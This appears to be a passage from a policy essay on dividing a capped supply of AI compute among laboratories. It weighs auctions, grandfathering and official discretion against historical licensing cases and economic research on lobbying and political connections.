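Revenue is easier to audit, but allocating compute by revenue would favour firms that charge high prices, including those that can do so because they have few competitors. It would give nothing to a laboratory that released its models free. Revenue would also be hard to measure inside a company like Google, which uses its own models to improve search and other products without selling the models separately.

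Training is harder still, because its output is a model. If the regulator counted models, firms would train many small ones. If it used scores on capability tests, it would give the most compute to the firms with the most capable systems and reward them for building stronger ones, which would defeat a cap meant to slow the development of such systems. The EU can reward cement production while discouraging emissions because the two are separate, but an advanced AI system may itself be the hazard.

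Efficiency also means something different for compute than for emissions. A cement plant that beats its benchmark emits less for every tonne it sells, whereas a laboratory that beats a compute benchmark gets more capability out of each operation and so progresses faster under a fixed cap. That would be welcome if the cap were designed to save electricity, but it might not be if the cap were designed for safety.

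Benchmarks would also be hard to set with so few laboratories. The EU bases its benchmarks on the most efficient tenth of producers, but with five laboratories, one firm's figures would in practice set the standard for the others. The regulator would need to know how much computing that firm used per unit of output, which is one of the figures laboratories are least willing to reveal, and rivals could work it out from their own allocations.

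## Administrative assignment and official discretion

A regulator that can't find a fair measure of AI output could drop formulas and decide for itself which applicants get permits. Firm C, the efficient newcomer, would then have to persuade officials that it deserved three blocks, but it wouldn't need cash or a record of past use. Firm D, which knows the officials better, would be trying to persuade them too.

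### Four ways for officials to choose

In a comparative hearing, rival applicants present evidence for their own plans and attack each other's, and officials decide who would serve the public best. The criteria are broad, and nobody fixes their weights in advance.

Published scoring limits officials' discretion, because the agency announces the criteria and their weights before anyone applies. Suppose C and D compete for one block of compute and officials mark each out of ten. C gets 9 for its plans and 5 for security, while D gets 5 and 9. If plans make up 60 per cent of the score, C wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If security makes up 60 per cent, D wins by the same margin. An agency that sets the weights before seeing the applications can't use them to pick the winner, though officials can still favour an applicant when they give marks.

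Officials and a recipient bargain over the size of a negotiated quota, usually along with what the recipient must do in return. Negotiation can leave officials even more discretion than a hearing does, because there may be no rival applicant and no common standard. Countries in a compute treaty would probably get their shares this way.

Serving applicants in order of arrival leaves officials the least discretion, since they don't compare merits. But they still decide when the queue opens and closes and what counts as a complete application.

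### What an agency can weigh

Sastry and colleagues describe allocation as a way to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Governments could steer compute towards beneficial uses or spread it more widely across and within countries. The co-authors differ a lot on which of these schemes they would want. An auction can't pursue such goals by itself. A outbid B for a fourth block even though A's fourth block carried an expected cost of 3 to everyone else. An agency that had seen both firms' safety tests could have given the block to B.

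An agency might also know more than a bank. If lenders can't judge C's plans, C can't borrow to buy its third permit. A regulator with auditors inside the laboratories could perhaps judge those plans and assign C the permit. The total would then be 88, the best possible, compared with 85 in the auction where C runs out of cash.

Perfect officials add 3 to the auction's total, but bad ones can lose far more. If the agency favours D and gives three blocks each to A, B and D and one to C, the total is 74, which is 11 less than under the auction. Suppose officials either get everything right or favour D in this way. Assignment then beats the auction on average only if the chance of favouritism is below 3 in 14, or roughly one in five. This comparison also leaves out the 60 that the auction raises for the treasury. An agency can charge for permits too, but C can't pay 18 in advance and would have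 to pay out of later revenue.

Discretion is easier to justify if some uses of compute are very dangerous. If A's project carried an expected harm of 30 instead of 3, an agency that reliably stopped it would be worth having even if it sometimes favoured D. The case for discretion therefore seems to rest mostly on safety. C's lack of cash is a smaller problem, and a loan or one free permit would fix it.

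Resale would undo most of the waste from favouritism. D could sell two of its three blocks to C and one to A at 6 each, which would bring the total back to 88, and D would receive 18. But an agency that picked firms for their safety record can hardly let them sell to any buyer. It will probably ban resale or require its approval for each buyer, and then its mistakes will last until the next round.

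### American hearings and what officials could find out

Honest officials may not know enough to assign the blocks well. If the agency couldn't tell the four firms apart and gave each two and a half blocks, the total would be 79.5, counting half a block at half its value. Even if better-informed officials made only one mistake, giving one of C's blocks to D, the total would be 84, which is worse than the auction.

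The FCC spent decades trying to distinguish between competing applicants for broadcasting licences. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not grant one of two conflicting applications without also hearing the other, and comparative hearings became the usual way to award contested licences. Lawyers called witnesses and cross-examined rivals, an examiner recommended a winner, and the commissioners made the final decision.

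In 1965 the FCC published the factors it would consider in choosing among applicants for broadcast licences, including whether the applicant owned other stations, whether its owners would work at the station full time, what programmes it proposed and how it had behaved as a broadcaster before. The FCC gave these factors no numerical weights. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owners who ran their own stations. The FCC had applied the preference for 28 years without gathering evidence that it produced any of the benefits the agency claimed.

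An agency that judged AI laboratories could easily repeat this. For example, it might give laboratories credit for the size of their safety teams for years without checking whether those with larger teams had fewer accidents. A scoring system would make the credit more predictable but no better supported by evidence.

The formal procedure also did not stop a commissioner from selling his vote. In 1957 the FCC gave Miami's Channel 10 to a subsidiary of National Airlines, although the examiner had recommended another applicant. Congressional investigators then learned that Commissioner Richard Mack had taken money from a lawyer friend who was helping the airline. Mack resigned in 1958, and the FCC later took the licence away. Statistical evidence from many decisions is needed to show how often connections mattered, because one scandal cannot establish that.

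Hearings were also slow. When the FCC invited applications for mobile telephone licences in the 30 largest American markets in 1982, it received nearly 200. It soon gave up on hearings for the smaller markets and turned to lotteries. The agency told Congress in 1997 that licences awarded by hearing had taken about two years on average from application to grant, compared with less than eight months for those it auctioned. (The hearings don't deserve all the blame for America's late start in mobile telephones, since the FCC had already spent more than a decade deciding which frequencies to use.)

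Two years is a long time in AI. If officials had opened a hearing on OpenAI at the start of 2024 and closed it at the end of 2025, they would have been judging plans made when the company had about a sixteenth of the compute it had by the end.

### Sweden's contest and what the winners promised

Sweden awarded its 3G licences by contest in 2000, the same year as the British and Dutch auctions. Ten groups applied for four licences, and the state charged 100,000 kronor per licence, a tiny fraction of the £4 billion or more that each British winner paid. The regulator first rejected applicants whose finances, experience or technical plans it considered inadequate. It then compared the rest on how much of the country they promised to cover, and how soon. In December it chose Europolitan, Tele2, Orange and Hi3G, a venture led by Hutchison.

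Telia, the former state monopoly and Sweden's largest mobile operator, was refused a licence because the regulator found its technical plan inadequate. The Swedish state still owned about 70 per cent of Telia at the time, so the refusal is good evidence that assignment doesn't always favour well-connected incumbents. Telia challenged the decision in court without success, but it was not shut out for long, because it then agreed to build a network jointly with Tele2, which had a licence.

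The winners promised to cover 8.86 million people, practically the whole population, by the end of 2003. None met that deadline. Orange left Sweden without opening a network, and the others took years longer than promised.

This was partly because investors lost their enthusiasm for 3G soon after the contest, which also hurt firms that had bought licences at auction. But the design of the contest made things worse, because it rewarded big promises and so led applicants to make them. A firm that offered only what it was sure it could build would probably have lost. Britain had instead set the same coverage target for every winner, so nobody could win a licence by promising more.

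The Swedish regulator also had little to threaten the winners with. It could have withdrawn their licences, but that would have left customers with even less coverage.

Laboratories competing for compute would behave the same way. If the agency gave points for the share of compute that a laboratory promised to spend on safety research, one would offer 20 per cent and the next 30. Annual permits would give the agency a better threat than Sweden had, because it could cut next year's allocation for any laboratory that broke its promise. But it might be unwilling to do this to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

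### India's queue

In September 2007 India's telecommunications department announced that it would accept applications for mobile licences until 1 October, and it received 575. On 10 January 2008 it announced that it would consider only those that had arrived by 25 September. It also changed its first-come, first-served rule so that priority depended on how quickly a firm met the conditions for a licence, including payment. Firms had a few hours that afternoon to collect their letters and start paying, and some arrived with bank drafts already prepared.

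The department issued 122 licences at prices set in 2001. Swan Telecom, a newcomer, paid less than $400 million for its licences, and within months the Emirati operator Etisalat agreed to pay about $900 million for roughly 45 per cent of the company. Etisalat bought new shares, so the money went into the business rather than directly to Swan's owners, but the price still implies that the licences were worth far more than the state had charged. India's national auditor put the public loss at up to 1.76 trillion rupees, then about $39 billion. Criminal investigators later used a figure less than a fifth as large.

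In February 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences, calling the process arbitrary and unconstitutional. It also criticised the queue, because people with access to those in power can find out early when to apply. In December 2017 a trial court acquitted the former telecommunications minister, A. Raja, and the other defendants, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The investigators appealed.

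The two rulings are compatible because the Supreme Court was deciding whether the process was lawful, while the trial court was deciding whether particular people had committed crimes. Officials can change who gets very valuable rights by moving a date, and it may be impossible to prove afterwards why they did it. In the example, D would only need a contact to tell it when to apply.

The cancellations also hurt companies that had invested in a licence holder but had done nothing wrong themselves. Some had already built networks and signed up customers. A laboratory that built a data centre relying on a doubtful compute permit would run the same risk.

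### Country quotas for AI chips

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule of January 2025, is the closest any government has come to rationing AI compute by official decision. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, so a shared limit applied within each of those countries, but it didn't cap the world's total compute.

The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main limits in numbers of advanced GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use. The rule itself used a unit of processing performance, and the fact sheet's 50,000 GPUs correspond to about 50,000 H100s.

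| Recipient | Limit | What officials decided |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 allied countries | None | Which countries were on the list |
| Small buyer elsewhere | About 1,700 GPUs a year | Almost nothing |
| All ordinary buyers in one other country, together | 50,000 GPUs for 2025 to 2027 | Each licence, until the quota ran out |
| The same, if the country's government signed an agreement | Up to 100,000 GPUs | The terms of the agreement |
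| "National" trusted company | 320,000 GPUs in a country by 2027 | Whether the company qualified |
| "Universal" trusted company | 7 per cent of its worldwide capacity in any one country | Whether the company qualified |

China and other countries under arms embargoes were outside this scheme, and applications to export to them generally faced refusal.

The ordinary country quota was in effect first come, first served. An exporter needed a firm purchase order, and officials would normally approve it if any of the quota remained and refuse it otherwise. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff objected to giving every country the same number, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". An equal quota protects countries against favouritism, but India has well over a thousand times as many people as the Solomon Islands. The quota was also small, at about 3 per cent of the compute OpenAI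 had at the end of 2025.

Trusted status mattered much more than the quota. A single national trusted company could import more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined, and several such companies could operate in the same country. Their chips didn't count against the country's quota, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. To qualify, a company had to meet standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains, among other things, and pass a review by several government departments.

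Bids leave out these considerations, and the government published many of them in advance. But judging whether a company's security is good enough takes experts, and a large company can afford more of them. The universal status also directly favoured large companies. A company with a million H100s could place 70,000 in a country, while one with 100,000 could place only 7,000. This was a form of grandfathering, but the allowance grew with the company instead of staying fixed at a base year.

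The quotas were never properly tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

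The department dropped the rule by press release and told its officials not to enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said the quotas remained legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against them, because the government has five years to bring a case. According to Miller & Chevalier's mid-year review, *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the department had still not formally repealed the rule. Exporters could not know whether a later administration would punish them for breaking a rule that the current one had said it wouldn't enforce.

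In early 2026 the department circulated a draft replacement that tied foreign buyers' access to chips to investment, then withdrew it in March. An official told Reuters that the draft had never got past an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft would have made access depend partly on what a buyer could offer in return, which is close to a negotiated quota.

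Meanwhile, the policy on sales to China loosened in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to customers in the United States, and that the exports won't delay American orders. Officials can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets these conditions. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

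Within twelve months, the US government published a three-year plan for sharing out chips, abandoned it and reversed its presumption against some sales to China. It may have had good reasons each time, but a laboratory deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know what officials will want several years from now. A firm with people in Washington will usually find that out sooner than one without.

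### Singapore's calls for data centres

Singapore has gone further than the United States in choosing between applicants. It has little spare land or clean energy and paused the growth of data centres until 2022. It now releases new capacity through competitive calls run by the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The calls allocate megawatts of data-centre power, which limits how many chips an operator can run but not the quality of those chips.

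| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Results | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

The pilot call was open for four months, according to EDB and IMDA (2022), and the agencies then took almost eight more months to choose the winners. They announced the results in *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (EDB and IMDA, 2023) and said they aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the next call did not open for well over two years.

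Some of the requirements for that call were precise. EDB and IMDA's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) required applicants to draw at least half of their power from approved green sources and to use no more than 1.25 units of electricity for each unit that reached the computing equipment. Inspectors can check both once a centre is running. Applicants also had to describe how they would strengthen Singapore's position as an AI hub and benefit its economy. The agencies would assess everything "holistically" and published no weights. A company with a "uniquely differentiated" proposal could approach the government separately, so firms that could offer enough could negotiate outside the contest.

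The four winners in August 2026 each got 50 MW. EDB and IMDA's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) credits them with bringing in advanced computing, funding research with local partners and exceeding the minimum environmental standards. It gives no scores and doesn't name the losers, so outsiders can't tell how close the contest was or whether a small applicant with a good plan narrowly missed out.

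The Star's *Singapore allocates 200MW of new data centre capacity to four operators* (2026) reports that all four already ran several data centres in Singapore. This fits the suspicion that officials favour incumbents, but experience is also a sensible criterion for choosing who builds a 50 MW facility. Temasek, the state's investment company, has also long been among the owners of Keppel and ST Telemedia, but neither company won anything in the pilot call, where the awards went to foreign companies, including Chinese ones. Two rounds with four winners each are far too few to show a pattern.

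The calls do show how long it takes for a decision to become usable compute. Equinix won 20 MW in the pilot. According to The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024), the company expected to open the building in the first quarter of 2027, about four and a half years after the call began. Most of that is construction time, which an auction winner would need too. But the delay means officials often won't know whether they chose well until after they have run the next contest. The agencies plan to consider a third call 18 to 24 months after the second.

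### Uniform rules and case-by-case judgment

Governments could avoid judging individual laboratories by applying the same numerical rule to all of them. The AI Futures Project compared the two approaches in August 2026. Its uniform rule would require each frontier company to devote fixed shares of its compute to outside customers and to published safety research. Its case-by-case alternative would have outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would lead to a catastrophe. The government would then limit that risk, perhaps to around 1 per cent a month.

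A hostile government could use the risk assessments against a company it disliked more easily than it could use the uniform rule. It could appoint assessors who shared its views or pressure the existing ones, and the company would struggle to prove that a high estimate was biased. Under the uniform rule, an auditor checks how much compute went where. A company could still bribe someone to overlook a violation, but the AI Futures Project argues that such corruption is easier to catch because the facts are more clear-cut.

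It also concedes that the uniform rule gives up a good deal of safety. Fixed shares slow progress mostly while AI systems are still fairly weak, when extra time is worth less than it would be later. They also don't reward a laboratory for choosing a safer but more expensive design, or for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A limit on risk would give companies reason to do both, and even to agree on safer methods that need ten times the compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a well-run system of risk limits would be ideal, but it worries that such a system needs competent assessors, and that companies would press them to find little risk.

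Its claim that a government couldn't use uniform compute rules to punish one company seems slightly too strong. A requirement to spend 70 per cent of compute on outside customers would hardly affect a laboratory with a popular chatbot, but it would be very hard on a research start-up with no customers or a laboratory that mainly served its parent company. A government could choose the percentages to hurt such a firm, though it would have to do so openly, and the rule would also apply to any other company in the same position.

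The proposal also avoids the hardest part of a shared cap, dividing it among firms, because each firm's limit depends only on its own compute. When a shared cap reduces the total from fifteen blocks to ten, officials must decide what equal treatment means. If every firm cuts its use by a third, the result is the same as grandfathering. If every firm gets the same amount, firm D receives two and a half blocks that others could use better. Both rules protect a laboratory from an official with a grudge, but neither accounts for how safely the laboratory works.

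An agency could limit its judgment to whether each laboratory met a published safety standard, then let those that passed bid for permits. Officials could still fail a laboratory unfairly, but they could not give a favoured one three blocks free, and a rejected laboratory would have a specific finding to challenge in court. The agency could no longer prefer a very safe laboratory to one that barely passed, and C would again need cash to bid.

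## Evidence on lobbying and political connections

When officials help decide who gets permits, firms have a reason to spend money persuading them. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to obtain a valuable right from the state instead of producing something. The ten permits in the example are worth 60 a year, so the four firms have a strong reason to lobby, and firm D, which knows the officials, should gain more than the others from each unit of money it spends.

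### The lobbying contest

Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of rent-seeking in 1980, and Hanley and MacKenzie (2010), in *The Effects of Rent Seeking over Tradable Pollution Permits*, apply it to emissions trading. Each firm's share of the permits equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. If one firm spends *s* and all the firms together spend *S*, that firm gets a fraction *s*/*S* of the rent *R*, and it pays *s* whatever happens. Another dollar of lobbying raises its share by (*S* − *s*)/*S*², so it stops spending when

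*R*(*S* − *s*)/*S*² = 1.

With *n* identical firms, *S* is *n* times *s*, and each firm spends *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Four equal firms competing for 60 therefore spend 11.25 each, or 45 in all. Each gets permits worth 15, for a net gain of only 3.75. They would all do better by agreeing to lobby less, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

If all 45 went to work that was no use to anyone else, free permits would waste far more than the 3 that an auction loses when C runs out of cash. In practice, some of the money would simply be transferred to other people, as campaign donations are, and lobbyists may occasionally tell officials something they need to know.

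The economist Ashwin Rode adds political connections to the model by letting some firms lobby more cheaply. Suppose only C and D compete for the 60, and D's spending has twice the effect of C's. Each then spends about 13.3, and D gets two thirds of the permits, or a two-thirds chance of winning if there is only a single licence. After paying for the lobbying, D keeps 26.7 and C keeps 6.7.

A firm will not lobby if influence costs it far more than it costs its rivals. With three firms, each lobbies only if its cost for a given amount of influence is lower than the other two firms' costs combined. If A and B each pay 1 for that influence and C would have to pay more than 2, C does best to spend nothing. Officials would then hear only from A and B, the incumbents, and might not realise that a firm was missing.

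In Dickson and MacKenzie's model, the regulator can shield part of the allocation from lobbying. If a fixed formula decided 80 per cent of the allocation, the four firms would compete for 12 instead of 60 and spend 9 instead of 45 on lobbying. Dickson and MacKenzie assume, but did not measure, that the part open to lobbying is fairly small under an auction and larger under grandfathering.

### Honest officials and rich applicants

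Lobbying can send permits to the wrong firms even without favouritism. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in *Inequality, Lobbying, and Resource Allocation* (2006) that this can happen when officials honestly want to put a resource to its best use. The officials in their model can't see how productive each applicant is, so they treat heavy lobbying as a sign that the applicant has a lot to gain. But lobbying is less of a burden for rich applicants, so officials can't tell whether an applicant lobbies heavily because its project is good or because it is wealthy.

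Suppose A and C both want the last block. It is worth 6 to A and 9 to C, but C is so short of cash that spending a dollar on lobbying hurts it as much as spending two dollars would hurt A. A will therefore spend up to 6 and C only up to 4.5. An honest official who gives the block to whoever lobbies hardest will give it to A, where it is worth 3 less than it would be to C. Auctions have the same weakness, but in an auction A's money would go to the treasury.

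Lobbying can succeed by informing officials about the merits of a case, so its success is not evidence of corruption. To distinguish corruption from persuasion, researchers need a form of spending that could please an official without revealing anything about those merits.

### Exemptions from American tariffs

In 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on most imports from China and let American firms apply for exemptions for particular products. The Office of the United States Trade Representative decided each application separately. It had published criteria, such as whether the product was available outside China and how much harm the tariff would do, but no formula for combining them.

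*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions to the applicants' political spending. Officials approved 1,022 applications (14.6 per cent). The table shows how the chance of approval changed when a firm's political spending, relative to its assets, was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between firms).

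| Type of spending | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans, who held the presidency | +3.9 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.4 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.2 percentage points |

Fotak and colleagues interpret the results as favours for supporters and punishment for opponents, because a donation to Democrats would seem to tell an official nothing about a firm's need for imported parts. The effect of lobbying, however, could come from better information. They used donations from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so firms were probably not giving in order to win exemptions. Donors to the two parties may still differ in other ways that explain the results. The results held when they left out particular industries and states, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

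Judging by share prices in the five days around each decision, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median firm. Applications that met the published criteria were also more likely to be approved. Fotak and colleagues estimate that, without political influence, officials would have approved about 928 applications. That differs from the actual number by only 94, partly because extra approvals for some firms offset extra refusals for others.

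Punishment may also help explain why firms spend far less on politics than the contest model implies. A donation that helps under one government can hurt under the next. Some firms give to both parties, and Fotak and colleagues suggest they may be hedging. Their study covers a single administration, as the researchers acknowledge in their summary for the Cato Institute, so it can't show how often governments punish firms this way.

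The Department of Commerce handled exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year. An inspector general oversaw the process, and anyone could comment on an application. Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval among 14,671 applications, which they attribute to the oversight. But officials approved almost 89 per cent of these applications, and connections can make little difference when nearly everyone is approved. A tight compute cap would be more like the China process in this respect, because officials would have to refuse much of the demand.

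Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied the China exemptions with a much larger set of nearly 53,000 applications. They searched disclosure reports for firms that had lobbied on these tariffs in particular, and found that such firms were 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to win an exemption. For small firms lobbying added only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. For large firms it added about 40 points and for very large ones about 45. (With service companies included, the last figure falls to 30.)

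Very large firms with a subsidiary in China were an exception and gained almost nothing from lobbying. Eldes and colleagues conclude that officials took lobbying as a sign that a firm really was suffering, and then helped the firms that mattered most to American jobs and growth. These officials resemble Esteban and Ray's honest official, except that they may have preferred big firms on purpose.

The two studies seem to disagree about donations, but they could both be right because they tested different things. Eldes and colleagues, who found no bias towards Republican donors, tested whether donations made a firm's lobbying more effective. Fotak and colleagues tested whether donations helped on their own. C would struggle either way, because it is too small for its lobbying to count for much and has no record of giving to the party in power. A would do well if officials cared about the economy,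 while D would benefit if they favoured their friends.

### Free permits for polluters

Tariff exemptions have no fixed total, so one firm could gain without another losing. Carbon allowances are closer to compute permits in this respect, and Britain's first allocation is unusually well documented. The government published a provisional allocation for each plant in January 2004, firms could appeal, and the final figures followed in 2005. Rode compared the two sets of figures and counted each firm's links to Members of Parliament, using the public register in which members must declare gifts, shareholdings and company posts.

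Among firms with similar provisional allocations, industries and finances, those with more links to Parliament ended up with significantly more allowances. Rode illustrates the size of the effect with a 3.2 per cent increase, which would have given a firm with an average allocation about 27,600 more allowances. These would have been worth €276,000 at the €10 price expected at the time.

The provisional figures make this a better test than most, because they show roughly what each firm would have received if no firm had appealed. But it is not clear what the links did. About 30 of the 47 firms with links gained from the appeals, and so did a similar share of firms without them (130 of roughly 200), so the result must depend on how much firms gained, not whether they gained. Links to Labour members were no more useful than links to Conservatives, although Labour was in power, which is odd if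 ministers were rewarding friends. The links may partly identify firms that were good at dealing with government and wrote better appeals.

Nobody recorded what firms spent on lobbying, so Rode used the contest model to estimate it. The estimated waste was more than €100 million in the version of the study published in 2021, and at least €137 million in an earlier draft. These estimates assume the model is right, so they aren't evidence for it. The waste is small compared with the value of the allowances, which was about €2.5 billion a year at €10 each. Most of the provisional allocation remained in place after the appeals, so firms were competing for only a small part of the total. A regulator might limit lobbying over compute in the same way by publishing a draft allocation and changing it only for stated reasons.

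Melnick tested whether ministers used free allowances in the same British system to win votes. If they did, plants in closely fought constituencies should have received more. Across 2,893 allocations in the first two trading periods, Melnick found that plants received 2.6 per cent more allowances for each percentage point by which their constituency was more marginal. Plants in constituencies held by the governing party received 16.8 per cent more.

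Neither result was statistically significant, and we can learn almost nothing from the second because its margin of error runs from a cut of more than 90% to an eighteenfold increase. Melnick's method relies on constituencies whose politics changed between the 2001 and 2005 elections, and few changed much. The study therefore doesn't support the suspicion about the government or rule it out.

Firms can also get favourable treatment by threatening to leave. Patrick Bayer (2023) compared plants owned by the same multinational company in different European countries. According to Melnick's summary, governments gave more free allowances to firms that could credibly threaten to move, which Bayer measured by whether their headquarters were abroad. A company has usually invested more in the economy and politics of its home country, so its threat to close a foreign plant is easier to believe. Connections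 may therefore not always help, because a laboratory that is well established and well connected in Washington may be unable to make a credible threat to leave.

The United States had faced similar pressures in 1990, when Congress created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Congress expected the permits to be worth about $5 billion a year and gave nearly all of them to power companies. The first phase used a simple basic formula that multiplied a standard emissions rate by the fuel a generating unit had burned in the late 1980s. For 2000 to 2009, however, the law contained about 30 provisions for allocating permits.

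Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), compared the permits each unit received with what it would have received under plausible simpler rules. They tested whether the differences were related to the strength of interest groups, seats on important committees or close elections. Rent-seeking was evident, but no simple theory of it explained the differences. The powerful bloc of states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal received fewer permits than it would have under the simpler rules. Some of these states may have given up later permits in exchange for more in the first five years. Others seem to have concentrated on protecting miners' jobs.

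This is a useful warning against counting permits alone. A laboratory that lost the argument over permits might win a tax break, a defence contract or a relaxed safety rule instead, and a study of the allocation would record it as a loser. (Both economists knew the programme from inside. Schmalensee had helped to prepare the government's proposals, and Joskow had advised the agency that ran it.)

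### Lobbying for a bigger cap

The sulphur law also included a "ratchet" that protected the cap from lobbying. If members of Congress won extra permits for their states, the ratchet cut everyone's allocation in proportion until the total was back at the agreed level. If officials had promised 12.5 blocks of compute under a cap of 10, a similar ratchet would cut every promise by a fifth. Firms could still lobby for a larger share, but this would not raise the total.

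Without such a rule, lobbying can raise the cap itself. In Hanley and MacKenzie's model, the regulator announces a provisional cap and then raises it in response to the total amount of lobbying, so firms collectively loosen the limit even though each lobbies only for itself. The extra permits also lower the price, which helps firms that expect to buy and hurts those that expect to sell, so buyers tend to lobby harder.

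An auction does not solve this problem, because all the bidders are buyers and gain from a lower price. If the cap in the example rose from 10 blocks to 12, and C had ample cash, the auction price would fall from 6 to 5. A would keep 15 instead of 10, B would keep 10 instead of 6, and C would keep 15 instead of 12. The three rivals would gain 12 a year in total and could lobby together for the change. The treasury would still collect 60, so it would have no financial reason to resist. For a cap meant to slow dangerous AI, this shared interest in raising the cap matters more than who gets which block.

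### Auction money and the choice of method

Economists often recommend auctions because they leave officials with no free permits to hand out. MacKenzie, in *Prices versus quantities with distributional rent seeking*, objects that auctions raise revenue that anyone might lobby for, whereas usually only the regulated firms compete for free permits. Since 2009, New York State has diverted some of its carbon auction proceeds from energy-efficiency projects to its budget deficit.

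MacKenzie is right that groups would still lobby for the $60 billion after the treasury collected it. But it would be under 1 per cent of US federal spending, and groups that want public money already lobby for it, so an auction probably wouldn't start a new contest as intense as the one among four firms lobbying over that sum alone. Congress could also decide in the original law how to spend the money, which would leave less to lobby over, although New York's experience shows that such decisions don't always last.

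Firms also lobby over which allocation method the government uses. In 1990, American power companies that were growing fast or had no permits of their own wanted an auction, because they worried that established utilities, which had less need of one, would refuse to sell them permits at any price. In response, as Joskow and Schmalensee report, the law held back 2.8 per cent of each unit's permits for a yearly auction and gave the proceeds to the firms that had lost those permits.

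Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, argued in 2024 that satellite internet companies would compete for its customers and should have to buy their frequencies at auction, as it had. Starlink, the satellite service owned by SpaceX, wanted the government to assign them. Supporters of assignment pointed out that several satellite operators can share the same frequencies and that most countries assign them. A 2023 law already provided for assignment, and in October 2024 the telecommunications minister confirmed that the government would use it.

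In March 2025, Jio agreed to sell Starlink's service through its shops. In May, the regulator recommended charging satellite companies 4 per cent of their revenue, and an association of mobile operators protested that the charge was too low.

Jio favoured an auction because it had already paid for its own spectrum and an auction would have raised a rival's costs, not because it preferred auctions in general. A large laboratory with permits from an earlier free allocation might likewise come to favour auctions for all later entrants. When a firm recommends an allocation method, it is therefore worth checking how that method would affect its rivals' costs.

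### Lobbying over the rules of an auction

Once a government has chosen an auction, firms can try to influence who may bid. A and B can't profitably outbid C for every permit, but suppose they persuaded officials to admit only firms with three years' experience of running large data centres, which seems a sensible precaution. Without C, the price falls to 5, and A and B keep 25 a year between them, 9 more than the 16 they would keep if C could bid with ample cash. The total value of the compute falls from 88 to 75, and the treasury collects 50 instead of 60.

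The conditions attached to a licence can matter as much as the licence itself. Before Germany's 2019 auction of 5G frequencies, which raised about €6.5 billion, companies that sell mobile service over other firms' networks wanted the regulator to make the winners give them access. The regulator only required the winners to negotiate, and two of the companies, freenet and EWE TEL, went to court. In August 2024 the administrative court in Cologne ruled that the regulator's decision on the terms had been unlawful because the federal transport ministry had improperly influenced the regulator, which was supposed to be independent. The court ordered the regulator to decide again on the companies' request.

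The most valuable lobbying took place before the auction started, so the auction could be fair and no one had to tamper with the bids. The companies at least had a published rule to challenge, but the ruling came almost six years after the decision, when the winners had long been building their networks.

The table compares what an applicant for compute permits could lobby for under each method.

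| Target | Auction | Grandfathering | Administrative assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cap | A lower price for every bidder | More free permits for existing users | More permits for officials to give out |
| Base years | Nothing to gain | Years in which the firm used most | Credit for past experience |
| Exceptions | Discounts or reserved blocks | Extra permits for hardship, new sites or a threat to move | A waiver for one applicant |
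| Eligibility | Rules that keep rivals from bidding | A definition of "past use" that suits the firm | Entry requirements and deadlines |
| Scores | Only a pass mark for safety or finances | Benchmarks, if the formula uses them | The weights, and the marks for each firm |
| Revenue | A share of the proceeds | Nothing to gain | Lower fees |

Under grandfathering, most of the lobbying would come at the start, because once the law fixed the base years, a firm could gain little more unless the government was willing to reopen them. That early lobbying could be intense, since a small change in the formula might be worth billions every year. Replacing past use with a benchmark would move one block from A to B, so A would pay up to 6 a year to prevent the change and B would pay as much to secure it.

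Administrative assignment gives firms something to lobby for in every round, and an official can help one applicant without changing a rule. If C loses a block because D received a slightly higher mark for security, C may never find out why. Officials could publish every mark with the reasons for it, and an independent body could check the marks and reasons. The American tariff cases are consistent with the idea that such oversight helps, but they don't prove it.

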